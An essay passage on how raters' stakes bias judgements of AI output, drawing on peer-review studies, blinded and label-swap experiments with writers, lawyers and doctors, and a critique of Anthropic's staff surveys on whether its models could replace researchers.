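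Direct competition biases reviewers in the other direction. In *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (2016), Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing had people make images on a computer, submit them to exhibitions and review one another's work. Competition led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. The team also collected 23,627 ratings of the images from people online who had nothing to gain. Reviewers in the competitive version had rejected more images, but the ones they accepted were no better on average, because they had also rejected more good ones.

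Raters of AI systems can be in any of these positions. A developer who rates her own system is closer to a co-author than to a reviewer who once cited the applicant, so Li's finding that expertise outweighs bias is weak evidence for trusting the developer's ratings. An illustrator who rates an image generator is more like a participant in the exhibition game. A doctor who expects to use a diagnostic tool rather than lose work to it is perhaps most like an NIH reviewer. These analogies don't show how large a rater's bias is, but a team that collects ratings can often measure it.

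### Running the same regression on AI ratings

Suppose a company has built a tax assistant and wants to know whether to use practising tax advisers as raters. It tests the assistant on 1,000 questions from closed cases in which a court or tax authority has already ruled, so it knows which half of the assistant's answers were right. It sends each answer to one adviser who sells this kind of advice and one salaried accountant who does not. Both say whether the answer is good enough to send to a client, without knowing how the case ended. The figures in this table are invented.

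| Invented example | Approved when the answer was wrong | Approved when the answer was right | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants without a stake | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20 points |
| Tax advisers with a stake | 15% | 65% | 40% | 50 points |

The advisers are much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their gap is 50 points against the accountants' 20, so in Li's terms their expertise is worth 30 points. They also approve 10 points fewer answers overall, which is the estimate of bias. The regression that gives these numbers is

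approved = k + a·S + d·Q + c·(S × Q)

where S is 1 for an adviser and 0 for an accountant, and Q is +½ for a right answer and −½ for a wrong one. It gives k = 0.50, a = −0.10, d = 0.20 and c = 0.30.

The value of a depends on how Q is scored. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a measures only the difference in how the two groups treat wrong answers. It would be −0.25 here, and a team might conclude that the advisers were badly biased, even though experts are supposed to reject wrong answers. Centring Q on its average avoids this mistake.

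How much the bias matters depends on what the company does with the ratings. If it uses them to pick out good answers, the raters' ability to tell good answers from bad matters most, and the advisers are right 75 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the accountants. If it wants to publish the share of answers that meet a professional standard, the advisers would report 40 percent when the true share is 50 percent. The accountants would report the correct share, but only because they happen to pass as many bad answers as they reject good ones.

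The advisers in the example differ from the accountants in knowledge as well as in stake, so the 10 points could be the ordinary harshness of specialists that Boudreau and colleagues found. Li avoided this problem by comparing reviewers of similar standing, and the same NIH committee member was close to some applications and not to others. A feedback team can also vary the stake while keeping knowledge roughly the same. It can add experts who have no stake, such as retired advisers, or have each adviser rate some answers in the line of work they sell and some in another that they know but don't practise.

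A team can also test whether advisers favour answers that end by telling the reader to hire an adviser. The team would mark which answers do so and add two terms to the regression, one for the referral and one for the referral multiplied by S. If advisers approve more of these answers than accountants do, at the same level of correctness, the second coefficient will be positive. This coefficient is more useful than a single figure for bias, because lowering all scores equally has little effect on what a reward model learns.

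These estimates are more reliable when raters are assigned at random. Li had to search for a fair comparison because NIH matches reviewers to applications by subject, and her raw figure was about five times too high. A company decides who rates what, so it can assign raters at random. This matters most when the measure of quality is imperfect, as it always is. If interested raters receive better answers and the measure misses part of the difference, their higher approval will look like bias. With random assignment, errors in the measure mostly make both groups look less discerning than they are.

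The team also needs many cases. If the ratings are independent, 500 right and 500 wrong answers give a standard error of about 2 points for the bias in the example and 4 for the expertise. With 50 of each, the standard errors rise to about 6 and 13 points, and a bias of 10 points would be hard to tell from chance. In Li's study, the estimated bias was 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.2 even with 93,558 applications.

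### Choosing an outcome to stand in for quality

The later outcome has to exist for rejected outputs as well as approved ones. This rules out sales and user complaints after release, because nobody buys or complains about an answer that the raters blocked. The ratings must not have influenced the outcome, and it should not depend on people who share the raters' stake, which rules out the judgment of a second panel of tax advisers. A reward model's score is even worse if the same raters supplied its training data.

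For code, a team could run hidden tests on every submission and count the faults found over the next six months in both the accepted and the rejected versions. For diagnoses, it could use old cases that a biopsy or the later course of the illness settled, so that no patient has to receive a rejected diagnosis. Forecasts are the easiest to check because the event either happens or doesn't. Legal advice is harder because few disputes reach a court. A ruling is a good measure for those that do, but they are unusual, and raters who do well on them may do worse on routine contracts.

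User satisfaction is a poor standard for judging raters on factual work, although it is quick and inexpensive to collect. If users liked a flattering wrong answer, an expert who rejected it would look biased, and a rater who was fooled by it would look like an expert.

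## Testing professionals who rate AI work in their own field

Much professional work has no later result, such as a court ruling or a biopsy, to settle how good it was. If a novelist gives an AI-written story a low mark, no later event will prove her right or wrong. She may be protecting her trade, or she may have noticed clichés that other readers missed.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If she is protecting her trade, she is reacting to who made the story, so her mark should change when she believes the same text came from a different source. If she is more discerning, her mark should change when someone removes the story's faults. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment.

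### Writers judging AI imitations of famous authors

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers earned $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Three AI models received the same instructions, which contained twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the excerpt's content.

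The same 28 writers then judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work but did judge each other's, so they had some reason to want the human excerpts to win. Another 516 college-educated general readers also judged the pairs. Some comparisons were about writing quality and others about how well the writing captured the author's style. For 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on each author's complete books, then repeated the comparison.

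For the quality of prompted AI text, the trained writers' odds ratio was 0.13 and the general readers' was 1.82, where anything above 1 favours the AI. After fine-tuning, the figures were 1.87 and 5.42. These ratios look more extreme than the choices behind them. Each is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, and a reader who rejects one excerpt has to pick the other. So if p is the share of choices that went to the AI,

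odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that the writers chose the AI excerpt about 27 percent of the time. The table below gives the percentages for all eight ratios.

| Share of choices that went to the AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Style, prompted AI | 29% | 51% |
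| Style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

The writers had at least as much to lose from the fine-tuned models as from the prompted ones, because a model that can imitate a living author for a median cost of $81 is a more serious competitor than one that writes clichés. Yet they chose the prompted models' excerpts over those by members of their own group about a quarter of the time, and the fine-tuned models' excerpts more than half the time. Being determined to vote against AI can't explain this increase.

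Writers can vote against AI only if they recognise it, though, and fine-tuning made the text both better and harder to recognise. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Writers who simply rejected whatever sounded like AI would have produced much the same reversal.

The more AI-like the detector rated a prompted excerpt, the less often the writers chose it, while general readers hardly penalised such excerpts. Cliché density accounted for 16 percent of the link between detectability and the writers' choices, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25 percent. The rest could come from subtler faults that nobody measured, or from dislike of the source.

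Agreement between the writers is better evidence of discernment. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers' agreement about the quality of prompted text was 0.41, and the general readers' was 0.08. The writers' agreement rose to 0.67 when fine-tuning hid the source. It should have fallen if they had agreed only because they all spotted the AI.

Readers also had to explain their choices. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report that the writers tended to quote particular lines and discuss the narrator's point of view, while general readers more often praised writing that flowed or was easy to follow. One general reader objected to the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them.

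Chakrabarty later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them that AI had written some of the excerpts they preferred. One was "pretty horrified" because she had thought she could tell the difference, and many saw the models as a threat to their living. Their surprise suggests that they had not judged those excerpts by their source. But the interviews used pairs in which the writer had chosen the AI excerpt, where the writer was most likely to have failed to recognise it. The writers may have recognised the AI in many of the excerpts they rejected.

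Even after the AI was fine-tuned, the writers chose it for quality 12 percentage points less often than general readers did. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon instead counted majority verdicts, using a smaller group of 131 general readers, the gap was 6.7 points and could have been due to chance. Any remaining gap could be due to stake, recognition or taste.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, offer some evidence that experts and non-experts have different tastes. They modelled the preferences of 101 readers from measurable features of 1,471 stories, and the readers fell into two clusters. Most non-experts were in the cluster that favoured readability and rich vocabulary, while most experts were in the one that gave more weight to themes, rhetoric and the story's emotional course. However, each of the five combined datasets used only one kind of reader, so some of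 the difference between experts and non-experts may come from differences between the collections of stories. An expert who penalised AI on principle could also appear to have refined tastes, because the model would link their preferences to whichever features gave the AI away.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in 2024, so the 27 percent is a poor guide to how writers would judge current models. The evidence about the raters should stay relevant for longer. Under blind conditions, people with a clear stake preferred the competitor's work once it was good enough and no longer sounded like a machine. Readers in the study never knew the source, so we can't tell whether the writers would have made the same choices if they had known.

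### Professionals grading their own occupation

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare unlabelled work from their own occupations and justify their rankings in detail. The work included spreadsheets, legal documents and slide decks, which have more practical standards.

This design makes sure that graders know the job, and it doesn't tell them which work came from AI. Graders also have to give reasons, which makes a careless or purely hostile verdict harder to defend. But everyone who graded a task worked in the occupation that the AI might replace. Without a second group of experts who had no such stake, the results can't show whether that stake led graders to mark AI work down.

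The blinding was also incomplete. The team removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content alone, because changing them would have changed the work being tested. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The graders' reasons suggest that many of the low marks were deserved. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not followed the instructions. Output from Gemini and Grok frequently lacked promised files, which anyone can check. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. When the team prompted it to check its own work, the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

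That rise shows that graders rewarded better work, but it doesn't rule out a bias against AI work. Graders who marked down everything machine-made would still have preferred the cleaner PDFs. OpenAI's automated grader doesn't rule out a bias either. It has no personal stake in the results and agreed with the human experts 66 percent of the time, but OpenAI trained it to judge as the professionals do, so it may have learned any bias they have along with their standards.

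### When raters see through the blinding

Blinding works less well on people who know AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), annotators judged whether each of 60 articles, half of them AI-generated, was written by a person or a language model. Those with little experience of such tools did about as well as chance, while five frequent users were highly accurate. This is a problem for developers because people who rate AI output for a living get daily practice at recognising it.

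Three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers by physicians and by ChatGPT to real questions about drug treatment, and rated the physicians' answers higher. The evaluators were formally blinded, but all three could reliably tell which answers came from ChatGPT, and all three also co-wrote the paper. The physicians' answers may well have been better, but the blinding did little to protect the result from the evaluators' expectations.

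Other professionals find the source harder to guess. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a test in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. In another test, eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery struggled to tell AI-written abstracts from human ones. A developer therefore has to check whether blinding worked with its own raters and material.

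Asking raters to guess the source is an obvious check, but their guesses are hard to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists evaluated replies to letters from a newspaper advice column, some written by experts and others by GPT-4. The clinicians guessed the source correctly 45 percent of the time, no better than chance, and rated the AI's replies at least as highly as the experts'.

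Yet the clinicians gave much better marks to replies they thought an expert had written. On a five-point scale for emotional empathy, those replies averaged 4.12, while those they attributed to AI averaged 2.42. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards experts, but the clinicians could also have found a reply warm and concluded that a person must have written it. A correlation between guesses and marks can't show which explanation is right, so the experimenter has to randomize what each rater believes about the source.

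### Changing only the label

*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024) reports an experiment in which 33 lawyers and 42 law students judged two short acknowledgements of debt. People had written both, but each participant saw one labelled as AI-generated and the other as human-written, with the labels swapped between two groups. The documents scored 4.69 out of 5 for correctness with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Thirty-five participants rated the document labelled human as more correct, seven favoured the one labelled AI, and the rest rated them equally.

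Differences in the text can't explain that gap, because every document appeared under both labels. The label appeared to influence students (a gap of 0.62 points) more than lawyers (0.31), though this difference could be chance. If raters were motivated to protect an existing practice, the lawyers should have shown the larger gap. But students also have careers to protect, and both groups may just have expected AI to make legal mistakes. Participants could also have guessed the experiment's purpose fairly easily, because they saw the two labels side by side.

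In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays that came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants were shown it with an AI label. Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when it had the AI label. The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

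This is only weak evidence that the radiologists were protecting their main work, reading X-rays, because the difference between 0.53 and 0.22 is about 1.4 times its standard error and could be chance. There is much stronger evidence that they were better at telling good advice from bad. Wrong advice lowered the radiologists' ratings by 1.00 point and the other physicians' by 0.40, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. The label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnoses, so the radiologists may have disliked advice labelled as AI without trusting it any less in practice.

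In a follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, the label barely changed the ratings, possibly because the follow-up used only correct advice. People tend to forgive a machine's mistake less readily than a person's, so seeing two wrong answers may have made participants in the earlier study distrust the AI's correct ones.

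Professionals don't always penalise AI work. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), 447 Microsoft engineers completed 1,788 code reviews in October and November 2025. Learning that the code's author had used AI did not bias their reviews, but the author's seniority did. Hiding the AI label therefore doesn't blind a comparison if a senior engineer's name is still on the human work.

A rater may also think less of a person for using AI without thinking less of the work. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians read about a physician and rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the physician used no generative AI, 4.99 when the physician used it to verify decisions, and 3.79 when the physician relied on it as the main tool. Raters who are meant to judge a diagnosis should therefore be asked about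 the diagnosis, not about whoever made it.

Teachers made an error in the opposite direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was deliberately wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. A checklist showed which answers were correct. The teachers were randomly told that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, and then gave their own mark.

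When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI ended up 22 percent further from the fair mark after statistical adjustment, or 14 percent further in the raw averages. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The same teachers reported that they were on balance unwilling to let AI grade. If they had wanted to discredit AI marking, they should have been eager to correct its mistakes, but they corrected harsh marks less when they thought AI had given them.

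Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw the strict AI as more competent. This is hard to reconcile with their data, in which teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both situations. Whatever the reason, a label can make professionals rate AI too leniently or too harshly, so a developer can't correct for it by adding a few points to every AI score.

### Why a label effect is not yet evidence of a stake

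Judges can react strongly to authorship labels even when they have no stake in the outcome. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose an AI-written literary passage 47.8 percent of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5 percent when it was labeled as human-written, a difference of about 14 points. Thirteen AI models, which have no livelihood to protect, judged the same kind of passages and shifted by about 34 points, from 29.8 to 64.1 percent.

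Ordinary readers don't always show the effect either. *Know Your Author* (2026) describes an experiment in which 254 people read very short stories. Authorship labels had no reliable effect on how creative or enjoyable readers found the stories, although they assumed the human-labelled ones had taken much longer to write.

Raters sometimes have good reason to score work differently because it is labeled as AI-written. A lawyer who knows that chatbots sometimes invent court cases has grounds to mark down an AI-written brief if she has no time to check every citation. She would do so even if she were retired and no longer competing with AI. To measure the effect of having a stake, a developer has to find out how much more the label changes the scores of raters who have a stake than the scores of those who don't.

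### A procedure for testing a panel

Suppose a company has built a translation system, and working translators rate its output well below human translations. To learn whether to believe them, the company should start by having both kinds of translation rated blind, in the same file format and without the human translators' names and job titles. It can also fix trivial giveaways such as unusual bullet points, as Franke Föyen's team did, provided it edits the human and machine versions alike. Heavier editing would change the quality the raters are supposed to judge.

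The company then needs to know whether translators can recognise the machine's work. It can ask the raters once they have finished, but it should also have a separate panel of working translators guess the source without rating anything. This avoids the problem with the Swedish clinicians, whose guesses could have been a by-product of their own marks. If the panel does no better than chance over several hundred guesses, recognition is unlikely to explain the low marks. If it does better, the company should check whether, among equally accurate translations, the raters are harsher on those the panel found easy to identify.

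The next step is to add experts who don't sell translations, such as retired translators, and to assign documents at random to them and to working translators. Retired translators may feel loyal to their old profession, so they aren't fully disinterested. Bilingual lawyers could rate translated contracts as a further check.

The company also plants errors that any competent translator would agree are errors, such as a missing "not" or a wrong dosage. It should plant them equally often in human and machine translations and give the unaltered versions to other raters. If only the machine translations contained planted errors, raters might learn to distrust the machine, as may have happened with the X-rays. (The same items can serve as seed questions for deciding how much weight each rater gets.)

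Finally, the company shows some translations with a randomly chosen label that may be false. This part should come last or go to fresh raters, since it reveals what the company is testing. Raters should agree beforehand to a study in which some information may be inaccurate, and the company should explain the deception afterwards. It should also keep these ratings out of its training data. A developer's staff could take a similar test in which the names of their own model and a rival's are swapped.

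The results might look like this.

| Invented example: average score out of 100 | Sound, labelled human | Sound, labelled machine | Faulty, labelled human | Faulty, labelled machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working translators | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Retired translators | 80 | 76 | 55 | 51 |

Working translators rate a translation 10 points lower when it is labeled as machine-made, and retired translators rate it 4 points lower. The 4-point drop probably reflects a general distrust of machine translation, and the additional 6 points are the best estimate of the effect of having a stake. A planted error lowers ratings by 30 points among working translators and 25 among retired ones, so the working translators are also somewhat more discerning.

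The low marks the translators gave in the blind round could therefore be partly deserved. If the separate panel could not recognise the machine's work, the 10-point penalty should not have affected that round, and the company can keep using working translators as long as it hides the source. If the panel recognised the machine's work easily, part of the penalty probably affected the blind ratings too.

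Other results would be easier to interpret. If the label made no difference to working translators and they caught more of the planted errors than the retired translators did, the company should assume that its system has faults and ask the working translators to point them out. If they caught no more errors than the retired translators but reacted much more strongly to the label, their stake would be the more likely explanation. If the label affected both groups equally, that would suggest a shared distrust of machines, which blinding can also reduce.

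The extra 6 points could still reflect another difference between the groups, such as age or experience with AI. To help rule this out, the same working translators could also rate a type of document they understand but don't sell, as in the test of tax advisers.

The test is expensive. If scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 15 points and the ratings are independent, the company needs about 200 ratings per label from each group, or 800 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point difference. If each rating took an hour, as a GDPval comparison did, that would be 800 hours of expert time. A company with less money could test only for a large bias, since detecting a 12-point difference takes a quarter as many ratings.

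These checks can all miss a sincere bias towards one's own way of working. Translators may be trained to prefer a formal style, for example, and they would mark down a plainer machine translation whatever its label. The planted errors would not expose this bias, because a plain style is not an error. The company would have to ask the people who use the translations whether they want the formal style too.

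## Using AI developers' judgements of their own systems

Engineers at an AI company who rate its newest model are judging their employer's product, which some of them helped build, whereas a translator who rates a translation system is judging a competitor. The company may still need the engineers' opinion, because few other people have used the model for the work in question.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties its safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. In early 2026, one threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that can do AI research might speed up AI development so much that the company's safety checks can no longer keep up.

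Anthropic used to rule out that a model could replace a researcher by showing that it failed automated tests of short research tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that these tests had become too easy by February 2026. On one task, the model used experimental tooling to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Passing such tests doesn't prove that a model can replace a researcher, but it removes the evidence that it can't. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had the same problem in June, when 38 of its hardest software tasks were not enough to set an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do.

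Anthropic's staff could describe weaknesses that the tests missed. They reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise a plan when it got new information, lost track of large codebases and lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at its "high" threshold for AI self-improvement if it would help the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI would find that definition hard to apply without asking the researchers for their own judgement, whether in a survey or in conversation.

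### A stake that pulls both ways

Admitting that a model has crossed a threshold can mean extra security, more paperwork and a later release. An employee who owns shares in the company therefore has a reason to say that the model hasn't crossed it, but also a reason to call the model extremely useful, because that helps sell it. Anthropic told customers on its launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that the models had helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Motives also vary between employees. An engineer may not want to believe that software could do her job, while a colleague who worries about AI may hope that a high estimate will lead to more caution.

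For Opus 4.6, the incentive to deny the capability was weaker than it looks. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a level of security that it already applied, plus a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals. It had already promised to write reports to that standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult, subjective assessments of capability. Other developers could also adopt a safeguard before asking their staff whether the model needs it, so that staff have much less reason to skew their answers.

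### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether, within three months, better tooling could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave a final result of 0 of 16.

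METR examined the survey because Anthropic later relied on it in a report on catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on METR's own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

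METR's most serious objection to the questionnaire was that its lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered both a 1 percent chance and a 49 percent chance. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that none of them thought the model would probably qualify, even though a 40 percent chance of a dangerous capability is alarming.

The survey's wording also pointed to an answer. The title named the safety level at issue, and staff read in the opening line that the survey was a main input to the decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR called these issues minor, along with the small sample. If all 16 employees in a random sample say no, up to about 17 percent of all staff could still disagree (at 95 percent confidence).

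METR also found that the figure of 0 of 16 was inaccurate. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 below 50 percent and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its risk report. It also expected the company to describe the assumed tooling improvements as "modest", as the survey had, because leaving out the word made the result sound stronger than it was.

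The follow-up is harder to assess. Anthropic had a good reason to question inconsistent answers. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although METR saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk, and some of the eleven may have misread the question too.

Suppose a company surveys 100 employees, of whom 20 think that a model qualifies and 80 don't. If 15 percent of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box, the survey will record 17 real yeses and 12 mistaken ones.

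| Invented example: follow-up after the survey | Reported yes answers (true number: 20) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 29 |
| Only those who answered yes | 17 |
| Everyone | 20 |
| Only those who answered yes, and 6 of the 17 real yeses give way | 11 |

Contacting only the people who answered yes gives a better figure here than contacting nobody, as long as the conversations are neutral. But it can only lower the number of yes answers, and it risks persuading the wrong people to change theirs. Anthropic published the original split of eleven, three and two, so readers could judge the follow-up.

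METR wasn't fully disinterested either, because it needed Anthropic's permission to publish and would need its cooperation for the next review. It worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the published review is critical, so the veto didn't prevent serious criticism in this case. METR could also say publicly that it was reviewing the report, which would have made a suppressed review easier to notice. Even so, METR aims in future to let companies redact its reviews but not veto them.

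### The fourfold estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on tooling. Anthropic did not follow up with the respondents this time, but suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

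Before any follow-up, about 30 percent of respondents gave higher-risk answers about each model, even though Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be above its previous trend in capability. The samples are too small to show that opinion hadn't changed, but such similar results for two models of very different ability are a poor sign for a question meant to detect a dangerous model.

Anthropic had also changed the threshold. To meet it, a model now had to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did neither, mainly because staff used it every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. This was a qualitative judgement by the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic acknowledged that its basis was hard to show to outsiders.

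Staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them compared with using no AI. Their estimates averaged about fourfold (geometric mean). But Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled the pace of overall progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed.

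The estimate is alarming if taken literally, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply from an AI safety research organisation. The reply uses a simple model of how faster staff affect progress. If L is how many times faster people work and computing power stays the same, then

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

The last third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Setting L to 4 gives about 1.75, and progress doubles when L reaches about 5.3, far below the 40 or so that Anthropic's statement implies. The exponent is a guess, but even with 0.3, the lowest value Redwood Research considered somewhat plausible, progress doubles when L reaches about 21. Two organisations could therefore accept the same survey answers and disagree about whether a model was close to the threshold.

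Redwood Research doubted the fourfold figure and guessed with low confidence that the true value of L was about 1.55. One reason for the gap may be that "productivity" has several meanings. Suppose an engineer uses AI to do in 40 hours what would take her 160 hours by hand. By one definition, she is four times as productive. But much of the extra work may be charts and small tools that she would not have bothered to make without AI. If she values the whole week's output only as much as 60 hours of unaided work, then by another definition she is 1.5 times as productive. She could honestly report either number, and Anthropic did not publish the question its staff had answered.

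Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the research advances that made Mythos Preview so capable, and they said AI had given them little help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence that AI wasn't yet driving its progress. The researchers knew best how they had worked, but they also stood to get more credit if the ideas were their own. When staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major discovery by itself, Anthropic investigated and found that the model's contribution was smaller than it had seemed. The company noted that checking only the positive claims could bias the result. As with the five survey respondents, nobody looked for cases where staff had given the model too little credit.

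### Errors without self-interest

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them even when they have nothing to gain from the answer. METR cited its own study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), as a reason to distrust Anthropic's survey. METR recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer with AI.

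METR paid the programmers by the hour, and they were not selling the tools. Outside specialists in economics and machine learning, who were not doing the work, predicted time savings of nearly 40 percent. Self-interest is therefore an unlikely explanation for the programmers' error. They misjudged the savings, so promising them anonymity wouldn't have helped.

The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is weak evidence about current models. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR estimated that programmers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, although the uncertainty ranged from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The estimate for new recruits was 4 percent less. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part,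 and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

In the first trial, programmers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, correcting for it would lower their fourfold estimate to about 2.7. This comparison is rough because the people and the tools were different. But it suggests that if Redwood Research's guess is right, poor calibration probably explains only part of the gap, and differences in what people meant by productivity may explain much of the rest.

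Enthusiasm and self-interest would bias staff answers in different ways. Staff who were too enthusiastic about AI would overstate both its usefulness and its ability to replace a researcher. Staff protecting the company's interests would also overstate its usefulness, but would understate its ability to replace a researcher. In the Opus 4.6 survey, nearly a third of respondents initially gave the answers that were inconvenient for Anthropic, which is some evidence against self-interest as the explanation. The result became convenient only after the company had spoken to them. A developer worried about self-interest should therefore examine how it processes staff answers as well as who gives them.

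A developer could separate the two kinds of error more directly by asking its staff and outside engineers to predict which of 50 specified tasks a model will complete, then running the tasks. It would do this for its own model and a competitor's. If staff are equally overconfident about both models, they are miscalibrated. If their predictions are consistently too high or too low only for their own company's model, their stake in it is the more likely cause, although familiarity could also contribute. The results could help decide how much weight each person's judgement deserves.

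### From surveys to outside interviews

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports no staff survey for the new model. Daily use by staff was still Anthropic's most important reason for concluding that the model could not replace researchers. Anthropic supported that judgement with other measures, including a test in which models diagnose real problems that its engineers had solved. It expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85 percent on the test, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The *System Card* also notes that METR suspected the fourfold estimate had been too high.

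Dropping the survey removed weak evidence, but it also made the judgement harder to check. METR could criticise the Opus 4.6 survey because it could read the questions and count the answers. Outsiders have no similar way to examine a general impression that a model isn't close to replacing anyone.

Redwood Research had suggested that a third party survey or interview staff, and METR did something similar at Anthropic in the autumn. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying the company, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the extra speed, AI alone would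 have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

When an estimate is close to a threshold, small choices of wording matter. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that, in the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been sincere,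 but the company had a stake in whether the figure was above or below two.

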